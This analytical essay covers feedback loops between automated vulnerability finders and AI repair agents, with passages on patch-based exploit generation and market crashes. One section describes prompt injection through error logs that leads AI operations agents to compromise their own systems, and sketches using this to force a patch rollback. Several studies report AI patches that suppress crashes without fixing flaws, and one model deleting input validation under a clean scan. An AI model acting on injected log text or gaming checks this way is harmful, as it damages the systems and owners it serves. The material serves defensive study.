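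Sequences like these are hard to compare after the first revision, because by then each kind of evidence has led to different code. Gao and colleagues therefore saved one wrong and one correct version of 27 of the functions and started every test from those. This time, the model was allowed to return the code unchanged. They repeated the whole experiment with Qwen2.5-14B, which is twice the size. Each number below is out of 135.

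| Evidence supplied with correct code | Broken by 7B model | Broken by 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Current pass or fail result | 0 | 4 |
| Current detailed report | 5 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as the stale report | 2 | 17 |
| Detailed report on an older, wrong version | 12 | 34 |

Of the twelve main comparisons, only the larger model's gap between stale and current reports remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The gap was about 22 percentage points, with a wide 95% interval of 9 to 37 points. Staleness may not explain all of it, since the same model broke 17 programs when it received neutral text of the same length. It changed the code in 78% of cases with neutral text and 82% of cases with a stale report, but in only 47% of cases with a current report. Almost any long message may have prompted it to change something.

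One function was supposed to encrypt text by shifting each letter four places along the alphabet, but the frozen wrong version shifted by twelve. The smaller model received the correct version along with the old report and changed the four back to twelve in all five runs. The inputs and expected outputs in the report were accurate, but the failures came from code that had since been replaced. A fixer that works through a queue of findings could make the same mistake whenever someone else has repaired the flaw first.

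These percentages come from small models working on short, public functions that may have been in their training data, so they are a poor guide to how a frontier agent would perform in a large codebase. Such an agent can usually rerun the tests before it edits, which should expose a stale report. Greater ability alone may not solve the problem, though, because the larger of the two models did worse with stale reports than the smaller one. That difference was not statistically significant and could be chance.

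### A guard that also blocked good repairs

Gao and colleagues then tried a guarded version of the loop as a remedy on the 7B model. It tied each report to the exact code it described and accepted a patch only if the patch passed additional tests. Otherwise, it kept the last version that had passed.

Starting from correct code, the unguarded loop broke 13 of 135 programs and the guarded loop broke none. Starting from wrong code, the unguarded loop repaired 100 programs and the guarded loop repaired 93. Overall, the guarded loop ended with an accepted and correct program in 211 of 270 runs, and the unguarded loop did so in 219. Gao and colleagues had decided beforehand that the guard should lower this success rate by no more than 5 percentage points, but the data could not rule out a larger drop. The guard's benefit is also uncertain, because all 13 breakages came from three functions.

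Further trials of the guard used 24 real bugs from nine Python projects and four models. The results are nearly uninformative because the agents rarely finished. In 288 runs per model, the loop accepted a repair in 5, 12, 6 and 4 runs. With one model, the guard let six wrong repairs through because its tests failed to catch them.

### What a backlog costs

An owner may care less about the share of correct programs than about the queue of open findings. Let $r$ now be the average number of new findings that each repair creates. Repairing $N$ findings creates $Nr$ more, repairing those creates $Nr^2$, and so on. If $r$ is below 1, the total number of repairs is

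$$N(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{N}{1-r}$$

For a backlog of 100 findings, this gives:

| $r$ | Total repairs | Rounds until less than one finding is expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 143 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 44 |

The cost rises steeply near 1. An increase from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 2,000 repairs.

At $r = 1$, each repair creates, on average, one new finding for the one it closes, so the queue stays at about 100 however many patches the fixer writes. Above 1, the queue grows. At $r = 1.2$, it gets 20% longer each round and passes 600 after ten rounds. A faster fixer would then just make the queue grow more quickly. Speed would help only once better patches or better checks had brought $r$ below 1.

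Several studies cited here measure how often AI patches are wrong, but none measures $r$ in a running loop of finders and fixers. That error rate is related to $r$ but can differ greatly from it.

### How often are AI patches wrong?

The two most successful teams in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge were Team Atlanta, which won, and Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues put their patch accuracy at 83.8% and 79.2%, respectively. The other patches, about 16% and 21%, were semantically wrong, meaning they failed to repair the real flaw or changed what the program was supposed to do.

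Simpler agents did worse. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Code (a general coding agent, in an August 2025 version) and MultiRetrieval (a minimal patching loop) on the same flaws, then had two experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). Some patches stopped an infinite loop by capping the number of iterations, without correcting the mistake that made it infinite. Another stopped an image library from crashing but gave the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Zhang and colleagues describe only two cases where a patch added a new bug. In one, a stray `break` statement in the Shadowsocks JSON parser made part of the encoding logic unreachable.

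Those agents used a model from early 2025. Le, Shi and Xing of Northwestern University tested newer models on 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026). For each bug, they collected the tests that the project's developers had added with their fix. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%, so about a third of the crash-stopping patches failed those tests. Claude Sonnet 4.0, the oldest model tested, scored 77.7% and 43.8%, so newer models do better on both measures. Opus 4.7's patches passed the projects' older tests 94.6% of the time, so those tests were little help in telling good patches from bad.

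One of the bugs made PHP's `range()` function crash when given a number and an empty list. The developers corrected how the function sorts its inputs into types. A more defensive patch that rejected all mixed inputs would also stop the crash, but it would break some that PHP is supposed to accept, such as a number and a digit in quotation marks. Only the developers' new test distinguishes the two patches. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, suggests asking vendors whether their scores come from such tests or only from checking that the crash has stopped.

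Le and colleagues call a patch that suppresses the crash but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That seems too harsh on the defensive PHP patch, since users lose a feature but the patch does close the route to the crash. Their tests measure agreement with the maintainers, which is a stricter standard than security.

A finder's proof can also help the fixer pass the check more than it helps repair the flaw. When Le and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.0 the proof for each Go bug as a short, readable program, the share of crashes the model stopped rose from 69.4% to 95.2%. Its pass rate on the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

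*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. In each, the crash happens away from the code that causes it, so an agent can't find the mistake from the crash report alone. The researchers also moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code to stop agents from reproducing a remembered fix, because on an older benchmark about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' own. The best of the eleven agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.2% of the original crashes but fully solved only 59.2% of the tasks.

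The most pessimistic study comes from 1Password, which sells security software. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws made public between March and May 2026, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Chrome. Few of either model's repairs were complete. The researchers conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, add a vulnerability or hide an existing one than to fix the flaw.

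The researchers tested only six flaws and deliberately picked ones that needed complicated fixes. They also varied the instructions, sometimes including incomplete or incorrect information. The two models graded each other's patches, and people reviewed disagreements. As a vendor, 1Password may also have a commercial interest in the result, although it released its testing framework. The study is a good warning about difficult flaws, but its overall success rate shouldn't be used to estimate how often ordinary repairs succeed.

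### Why the wrong-patch rate is not $r$

A wrong patch adds to the queue only if the finder reports something because of it. What the finder reports depends on how the patch is wrong.

An incomplete patch often leads to another finding. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler should pack a function's arguments into a list when there are fifteen or more, but it sometimes didn't because of an incorrect constant. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and read the wrong memory. An agent added a check where the crash occurred but didn't fix the compiler. A similar operation on arrays still triggers the flaw, so a finder could report it there next. If the fixer responds with another local check, one compiler mistake can lead to a series of findings.

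Patches that break a feature may add nothing to the queue. In nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic, an agent stopped an overflow by deleting the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections. Users would notice, but a finder that looks for crashes would have nothing to report, so the patch contributes zero to $r$ even though it is wrong.

Correct patches can add findings too. Zhang and colleagues tested finders on PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, where one easily triggered timeout kept stopping the search before it could reach deeper bugs. Repairing the timeout would let the search go further, so the queue of findings would grow even though the code had become safer. Since the program has a finite number of old bugs, the part of $r$ that comes from uncovering them should fall with time.

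PatchBench's breakdown of Codex's results allows a rough estimate of $r$ for that agent. After its repairs, 18.3% of tasks still had a crash from the original flaw or a close variant, and 1.9% had a new memory error on inputs that should have been harmless. A finder that looks for crashes would therefore report about 0.2 new findings per repair, and 100 findings would take about 125 repairs. Codex failed to solve 40.8% of the tasks overall, so if every failure produced one new finding, $r$ would be 0.41 and 100 findings would take 169 repairs.

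This figure could be too high or too low. Shen and colleagues chose difficult flaws, which probably raises it. But their test inputs came from 20 minutes of fuzzing the unpatched program, so those inputs could easily miss a new flaw that only a fresh search of the patched version would find. The estimate also leaves out old bugs that a repair uncovers. Still, the top three agents each caused new memory errors on only about 1% to 2% of tasks, so new flaws of this kind alone are unlikely to push $r$ close to 1.

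The average can also hide findings that never clear. Suppose that 80 of 100 findings disappear for good after one repair, while the other 20 come back every time. The average $r$ in the first round is 0.2, so the formula predicts 125 repairs. But $r$ for those 20 findings is 1, so the fixer will work on them forever. Something like this is plausible, since all eleven agents failed the same 67 of PatchBench's 213 tasks, and a budget five times larger raised Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Some of the 67 probably fail only on the program's behaviour, so a finder that looks for crashes wouldn't report them again. For the rest, an owner would benefit from counting how often each finding returns and passing the repeat cases to a person.

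### Security over many rounds of editing

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) tested whether code becomes less secure as an AI repeatedly edits it. They started with ten pieces of C and Java code that had passed a security review. They then had GPT-4o, now an old model, "improve" each piece ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, with no human intervention between rounds. This produced 400 versions.

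The number of critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% over five rounds, presumably compared with an early round of editing, since the original code had no known flaws. Flaws of all kinds rose from an average of 2.1 per sample in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, while requests for better security led to 38. But only 27% of the security-focused rounds improved security overall, and most of those came early in the series. Later rounds tended to add complexity, such as extra layers of encryption that did not fit together properly.

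*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 24 Python and Java samples. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of the series ended with more flaws than they started with. When the instruction was to make the code more secure, 28.6% ended with more flaws.

Results for other models look much better when only critical and high-severity flaws are counted. The share of series that got worse was 10.5% with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. Only 2% to 3% of individual rounds raised the number of these serious flaws. The average number per sample barely changed, rising by 0.13 with GPT-5-Nano and falling by 0.01 and 0.13 with the other two. Because the counting rule changed along with the models, these figures don't prove that newer models are safer, but they also don't support a general claim that repeated editing makes code steadily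 less secure.

But automatic scanners miss some of the damage. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code for weaknesses that scanners overlook, such as missing safety checks. With GPT-5-Nano and no protection, 12.5% of series got worse by this measure. When a scanner rejected every edit that triggered a new warning, the figure rose to 20.8%, even though the scanner reported no new problems. In one case, the model was asked to simplify some code and deleted a function that validated user input. The database queries still matched the pattern the scanner checked for, so it gave no warning.

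Chen and colleagues suspect that a clean scan led the model to make bigger changes, but they did not test this. They reduced the figure to 2.1% by combining the scanner with functional tests, a limit on the size of each edit and a list of safety checks that the model could not remove. The model then completed only 77% of the editing tasks. All of these percentages depend on the judgement of an AI reviewer, which can make mistakes.

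Neither experiment includes a finder. The model received a general request to improve the code rather than a report of a particular flaw, and it had to change something even when the code was already good. The results are therefore more relevant to a fixer that keeps tidying code than to one that acts only on a proof of vulnerability.

### Loops that settled

Shellphish, a finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge, submitted no semantically wrong patches. Its system generated several candidate patches, chose among them, and fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submission. Zhang and colleagues think this strict filtering partly explains the perfect record, but that Shellphish also happened to patch flaws where mistakes were less likely. It earned less than a third of Team Atlanta's points for patches. Its result shows that a fully automatic fixer can have a very low error rate on the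 patches it submits, though it may leave more flaws unrepaired as a result.

The stopping rule also changed the outcome when Gao and colleagues replayed their 900 sequences of forced revisions. When the loop stopped as soon as the model marked its own program correct, it accepted a correct program in 70.3% of sequences, and 29.5% of the programs it accepted were wrong. When the visible tests also had to pass, it accepted a correct program in 77.8% of sequences, and only 2.4% of the programs it accepted were wrong. The second rule used about half a revision more per sequence on average, so further revisions helped in this case.

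Half of those sequences had bad feedback, which either described an earlier version of the code or reversed the pass or fail result. Bad feedback did not necessarily cause a loop to decline. When every report was detailed but stale, the share of correct functions rose from 0.687 to 0.713, then fell to 0.660. When the 14B model received correct code with a stale report, it still left the code working in 101 of 135 cases.

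Weaker evidence comes from mechanical engineering. In *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework*, Park and Chung (2026) built a group of six AI agents that design load-bearing structures. One agent inspects each finished design and, if it finds a fault, sends the design back with instructions. The group reached stable designs on problems where a single model struggled. But the strength of a structure varies smoothly, so this task is more like tuning an upload filter than restoring a missing bounds check.

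*Learning from Repair Experience* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a closer match, a repair agent called EvoRepair. After each round, it records what worked and what failed, then uses those notes in the next round. It stops when further rounds add too few repairs to justify running them. It scored 93.47% on the PatchEval benchmark and 87.00% on SEC-bench.

SEC-bench checks only whether one known crash has stopped, and Shen and colleagues found that Codex could pass 97.3% of the benchmark's tasks. Hu and colleagues' score on it is therefore weak evidence that their patches were correct. The loop settles because each round works only on flaws that are still open, so $\beta$ is zero for everything that has already passed. Patches that have passed are not revised, even if they are wrong.

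## What happens when attackers' agents read the repairs?

Attackers can read a repair as soon as the software's owner publishes it. The patch shows which lines were wrong, and machines that haven't installed it are still running them. An attacker's agent can compare the old version with the new one, work out what the flaw was and build an attack on the unpatched machines. If attacks follow, the defender will want to publish the next repair sooner, which gives the attacker's agent another patch to read.

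Stale evidence can mislead a fixer, but it is useful to the attacker, because the victims are still running the earlier version.

### Attacks derived from patches

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that a program could do part of the work of building an attack from a repair. Their method relied on the fact that many flaws exist because a program fails to check its input, and the repair adds the missing check. The new check shows where the flaw was and what kind of input the old version mishandled. Their system produced an input that triggered the flaw in each of five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds.

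Brumley and colleagues call these inputs exploits, but they count any input that makes the program do something unsafe, such as crash. The inputs are therefore closer to proofs of vulnerability than to finished attacks. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objects that a working attack takes five steps and that Brumley and colleagues had automated only one, which rarely takes a person more than a couple of minutes. The objection seems fair but is hardly reassuring, because Errata Security also expected that, for a major new flaw, somebody would build a working attack by hand within 24 hours of the patch.

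Brumley and colleagues worried most about how slowly patches spread. They cite a study of Windows Update in which it took about 24 hours for 80% of machines to check for a new patch. If those checks were spread evenly over the day, fewer than 1% of machines would have checked after ten minutes. An attacker who could build an attack in that time would find almost every machine unpatched, compared with at least the 20% that had not yet checked if the attack took a day to build.

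They suggested three remedies. A vendor could disguise the changes in a patch, but this might slow the program down, and a better comparison tool might still find them. It could send out encrypted patches and later release a short key to everyone at once, but users would have to wait to install a patch they already had. Or it could let machines pass patches to each other to speed up delivery, though this might still be too slow. Machines that are offline would miss both the key and the faster delivery. Disguise and encryption would also do little for open-source projects that develop their repairs in public.

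### Google's report of November 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) has now reported a system that carries out every step from patch to attack. The group found the system, which it named exploit_agent, on a server that the operators had left exposed. The November 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", describes the system.

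*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes exploit_agent, which links several AI agents and language models. It continuously compares the code of widely used software before and after each patch, infers what flaw the patch fixed, drafts an attack and runs it. The server that held exploit_agent also held stolen data and scripts for tasks such as guessing passwords. One script removed the backdoors that rival attackers had left on compromised machines.

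The analysts saw the software, the scripts and the stolen data directly. They inferred from comments in the code that the operators speak Russian, and from the victims' data that the operators were mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. It is also unclear whether exploit_agent or another tool on the server obtained the stolen data. The discovery is therefore strong evidence that attackers have built such a system, but weaker evidence about how often it succeeds.

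Accounts differ on whether a person was involved. Otto reports that the attack had no human in the loop at any stage. Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, reports that Google's "Stage 5" label covers attacks by AI models with at least one human operator. Both could be right if a person set the system up and then left it to run. A comment in the system's configuration file marks where the user should enter access keys, so somebody presumably had to enter them.

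Google's forecast also sounds more cautious than its announcement. It expects fairly simple attacks with little or no human involvement within three months and complex ones within six, according to InternetUA's *Google попередила про появу повністю автономних кібератак із використанням ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news article. Google also has a commercial interest in the threat, since its statement about the report promoted its automated repair service.

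Still, the change has been quick. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a hacking group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to a model to analyse known flaws and check attacks on them. Riley (2026) notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that, as of September, Google's analysts had still not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

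Many AI-built attacks still fail. After the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them did not work and were probably AI-generated. Security researchers had more success with two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers, using language models to build working attacks within a day of disclosure. A campaign that began four days after disclosure hit hundreds of organisations, and GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, believes the attackers also used language models. But attackers were already using the PaperCut flaws before disclosure, so this case shows how fast models can build attacks, not what they can learn from a patch alone.

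### How long are machines exposed?

Suppose a vendor publishes a patch on day 0. An attacker takes one day to turn it into an attack, and a customer takes ten days to install it. The customer is exposed from day 1 to day 10, or nine days. If $b$ is the time to build the attack and $m$ is the time to install the patch, the exposure is

$$\max(0,\; m - b)$$

An AI agent that builds the attack in an hour instead of a day extends this customer's exposure from nine days to almost ten. For a customer who installs every patch within a day, exposure rises from nothing to 23 hours. Faster attack agents therefore remove much of the safety that customers used to gain by patching promptly, while slow customers were already exposed for most of the time before they patched.

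Now suppose the flaw has two routes and the patch closes only one. The vendor publishes a second patch on day 20, and the customer again takes ten days to install it.

| Case | Days when an attack works | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The first patch is complete | 1 to 10 | 9 days |
| The attacker learns of the other route from the second patch | 1 to 10 and 21 to 30 | 18 days |
| The attacker learns of the other route from the first patch | 1 to 30 | 29 days |

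The third case is plausible because an incomplete patch narrows the attacker's search. In the Shadowsocks parser, a patch to one of the five faulty lines would be a strong hint about the other four. The customer would also believe the problem was over on day 10 and might stop looking for signs of an attack.

Whether a vendor should hurry to release a patch depends on what attackers already know. If no attacker knows about the flaw, the exposure begins when the vendor publishes the patch. Another week of testing then adds no exposure unless an attacker finds the flaw independently during that week. Skipping that testing makes a second exposure more likely.

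If attackers are already using the flaw, every day spent on the patch is another day of exposure. Suppose hurrying saves $s$ days but raises the probability of an incomplete patch by $\Delta q$, and an incomplete patch adds $E$ days of exposure. Hurrying then shortens the average total only if

$$s > \Delta q \times E$$

In the third case above, $E$ is 20 days, so saving three days is worthwhile if it raises the probability of an incomplete patch by less than 15 percentage points. If the increase is 25 points, the customer loses five days on average to gain three. By the same formula, five more hours of testing are worthwhile if they lower the probability by a little over one percentage point.

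Testing a repair justifies only a limited delay. The best agent on PatchBench left the original flaw or a close variant in 18.3% of its tasks. With $E$ at 20 days, those failures would add about 3.7 days per repair on average, so even a perfect check would not justify a longer delay while attacks were under way. Automated tests usually finish within that time, but a two-week review would take too long.

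These calculations treat each flaw separately, but repairs can affect each other. *Reducing Attack Surface by Learning Adversarial* (2022) models a defender who plans a sequence of patches across a network. The best plan can change abruptly as the network changes, and some changes undo earlier defensive gains. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that always repairing the latest finding may be a poor plan.

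### When leaving a flaw open made sense

DARPA's earlier contest, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, came closer than AIxCC to a feedback loop between opponents. For nearly 100 rounds, seven automated systems defended their own copies of the same programs and attacked everyone else's. They could also inspect the patched programs their rivals deployed.

Rivals could learn from a patch about a flaw they had missed and use it against teams that had not yet repaired it. They could also copy the patch. Shellphish's repair software could add a backdoor to its patches as a trap for any team that copied one.

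Teams also lost points by patching. A program went offline for one round while its team replaced it, and the team kept losing points if the new version ran too slowly. A secure program earned twice as much per round as one that a rival had broken into. Suppose 20 rounds remain, and a program earns 2 points in a round if it is secure and 1 if a rival breaks in. A patch that reduces performance by 5% earns nothing in the first round and 1.9 points in each of the other 19, for a total of 36.1. Leaving the flaw open earns 40 points minus one for each round in which a rival breaks in.

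The team should therefore leave the flaw open if it expects three attacks or fewer. With two rounds left, it should never patch, because patching would earn 1.9 points, while an unpatched program would earn 2 even if rivals attacked it in both rounds.

*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) applies game theory to such decisions. It notes that people still worked out strategy by hand, even when they had automated tools for finding, exploiting and repairing flaws.

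A company has much less reason than a contest team to leave a flaw open. In the contest, a team lost one point when an attack on it succeeded, and the damage ended with the round. A real attacker can steal data or install a backdoor that still works after the patch. But downtime is expensive for companies too, and an agent rewarded mainly for keeping a service online could also leave the flaw open.

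### Blaster and Welchia

Attackers can learn how to exploit a flaw by studying the patch that fixes it. In July 2003 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows that let attackers take control of machines over the network. The researchers who discovered it refused to publish the details. A blogger at Errata Security, who was then writing detection rules for a security company, worked them out from the patch to protect customers. According to US court papers, a Chinese group called Xfocus also reconstructed the attack from the patch, and the Blaster worm's creator built on that work. Blaster began spreading on 11 August, 26 days after the patch, and infected hundreds of thousands of machines.

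A week later, somebody released another worm, Welchia, that was apparently meant to help. It entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine, then searched the network for more machines to repair. Welchia both found and fixed vulnerable machines, with nobody supervising it and without their owners' permission.

Each copy of Welchia sent out a stream of small messages to see which addresses would answer, and the combined traffic overloaded networks. The worm disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the US Navy's internal network, among others.

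Welchia reduced the number of vulnerable machines, but each machine it repaired then ran a copy of the worm that searched for more. Traffic therefore grew even as fewer machines were left to repair. Suppose each copy sends 100 messages per second. A thousand copies send 100,000 per second and a hundred thousand copies send 10 million, even if only a few vulnerable machines remain. A worm that searched less as it found fewer vulnerable machines would have had a lower gain and done less damage.

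On 10 September Microsoft published another patch, for newly discovered flaws in the same part of Windows, so machines that Welchia had repaired in August needed another repair within weeks.

### Provoking a harmful repair

An attacker may also be able to cause a repair. Companies increasingly use automated agents that read error logs and alerts, then restart services, change settings or reverse recent updates. A log may record the web address that a visitor requested or the text they typed into a form, so an attacker can use these to feed the agent false evidence.

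Simple automated defences have long had this weakness. For example, a firewall may automatically block any address that appears to be attacking it. An attacker can forge traffic that seems to come from a company's main supplier, and the firewall, working as designed, will cut the supplier off.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Doomed"*, tested a similar attack on operations agents built on language models. They sent requests that caused errors and put text they had written into the target's records. The text gave a plausible but false explanation of the problem and led the agents to take actions that compromised the systems they were managing. The researchers also built a filter that removes such text before an agent reads the records, and it reliably blocked their attacks. These experiments show that the method can work, but not whether criminals use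 it.

An attacker could in principle combine this with reading patches. Suppose an agent has built an attack on the old version of a program, but the target has just installed the patch. If the attacker can make errors appear straight after the update, an automatic monitor may attribute the errors to the patch and roll it back, which restores the old flaw and lets the attack work. This case is hypothetical, but each part relies on behaviour that researchers or operators have already seen.

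False signals can also reach a fixer when no one is trying to provoke it. A fixer that treated every supposed PHP exploit in October as a real finding would have had to handle hundreds of reports in a few days, most of them worthless.

### Does prompt patching still help defenders?

All this may make patching sound more dangerous than it is. An unpatched flaw stays open indefinitely, while a customer who installs a complete patch is exposed for days at most. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, says in Matthews's report that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Installing complete patches protects customers from those attacks.

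The objection is right about installing patches. In the example above, a customer who installs in two days instead of ten cuts the exposure from nine days to one. Even when a patch is incomplete, installing it promptly closes at least one route sooner.

Publishing a patch is a more complicated decision, because it helps customers who install it and harms those who don't. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models this as a game between vendors, users and a hacker. Releasing an update discloses the flaw, and in the model disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. Such a hacker would probably have found the flaw anyway, so the patch reveals little. When searching takes a lot of effort, the patch may show the hacker how to attack every customer who is slow to install it.

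AI strengthens the case for publishing repairs by making it easier to search for unknown flaws. Google counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers had used before the vendor knew about them, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. But AI also makes patches easier to read, and Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to point models at patched flaws than to hunt for unknown ones. Publishing is probably still better for software that updates itself within hours. This is less clear for hospital equipment or factory controllers, whose owners may take months to install a patch or never install it.

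The case for installing patches faster is stronger than the case for writing them faster, because a hurried patch is more likely to be incomplete. So far, exploit_agent is direct evidence for only the half of the loop in which attackers' agents learn from repairs. The other half, in which defenders respond with hurried repairs that create the next opening, is still inferred from the timing example and the error rates of repair agents.

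## What do trading crashes show about automated systems that react to one another?

Automated programs have reacted to one another in financial markets for years, and the markets record every trade. Market crashes are therefore among the best-documented failures of interacting automated systems. The simplest example, however, comes from a bookshop and involves only two programs.

### A $23 million book about flies

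In 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, according to *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), but the two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, traced these prices to two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, whose programs each set a price based on the other's.

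Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the two rules. Profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by $0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$. Starting from the first prices that Eisen's laboratory saw, the rules give:

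| Round | profnath ($ million) | bordeebook ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 3.54 |
| 3 | 3.53 | 4.49 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 7.22 |
| 10 | 18.65 | 23.70 |

The tenth round matches the real peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* recounts that somebody at profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program lowered its own to $134.97. From there, the same two rules would have taken the price back to $20 million in about 50 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day.

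Each rule was reasonable by itself. Profnath apparently wanted to undercut its rival slightly. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy one from another seller if an order came in, so it needed a price that would cover that purchase. If either seller had kept its price fixed, the other's program would have set one price and stopped.

This is a positive loop, in which a rise in one price causes a rise in the other, so the prices kept rising instead of oscillating. To stop the rise, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21% instead of 0.17%. Neither program compared its price with anything outside the loop, even though Amazon listed used copies of the same book for about $35. The programs were not colluding to keep both prices high.

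### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

The crash of 6 May 2010 involved thousands of traders, but part of it may have worked in a similar way. The crash centred on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a reconstruction that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its main findings in *The Flash Crash*.

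Traders were already nervous, and there were unusually few buyers. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the joint report, an earlier sale of the same size took account of price and time as well as volume, and lasted more than five hours.

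Fast automated traders were among the first buyers. They rarely hold contracts for long, so they soon resold them, often to each other. The joint report found that in 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The sell program used trading volume as a sign of *liquidity*, which is how easily someone can trade immediately without moving the price much, and it had no way to separate this trading from real demand.

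A simple model shows how reselling can speed up such a program. Let $V_t$ be the volume in minute $t$, and let $B$ be the volume that other traders would produce anyway. If fast traders resell each of the program's contracts $h$ times within the minute, then

$$V_t = B + 0.09(1+h)\,V_{t-1}$$

Suppose $B$ is 20,000 contracts. With no reselling, the program's sales settle at about 2,000 contracts a minute. With five resales per contract they settle at about 3,900, and with eight at about 9,500. Above ten, the volume never settles, because each contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one further contract. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45:28, an average of roughly 2,600 a minute, so reselling probably sped up its selling but did not make it grow without limit for the whole period.

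By then, buyers' standing orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. The price had fallen nearly 5% in about three and a half minutes. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb, and by 3:08 it was nearly back where it had started.

Individual shares did worse, as traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50.

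### Did the fast traders behave differently?

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of more than 15,000 accounts to see whether fast traders changed their behaviour as prices fell. Using data from the three days before the crash, they picked out the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. The relationship between purchases and the price changed during the fall for slower intermediaries, but not detectably for these 16 accounts, which makes the fast traders harder to blame.

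The fast traders' unwillingness to hold many contracts mattered more. On all four days, they never held more than about 4,000 between them, or 6,000 including the slower intermediaries. While prices fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, more than five times that combined total. Other traders took most of the rest, probably while selling the matching shares, which would have spread the fall to the stock market. A test of the fast traders' programs on 5 May would probably have found nothing wrong, because the programs behaved much the same on both 5 and 6 May.

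Shortly before the pause, the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped further. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found signs that fast traders profit from other traders' delays. On the three days before the crash, fast traders made about 34% of the purchases that accepted an existing offer. Their share rose to 58% just before a price increase and fell to 15% just after. This fits with buying from slower traders who have not yet updated their prices. Attackers benefit from a similar delay when they exploit a flaw after its patch is released but before it is installed.

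The study does not independently confirm the joint report, because the regulators based part of their account on the study's first version, and all of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

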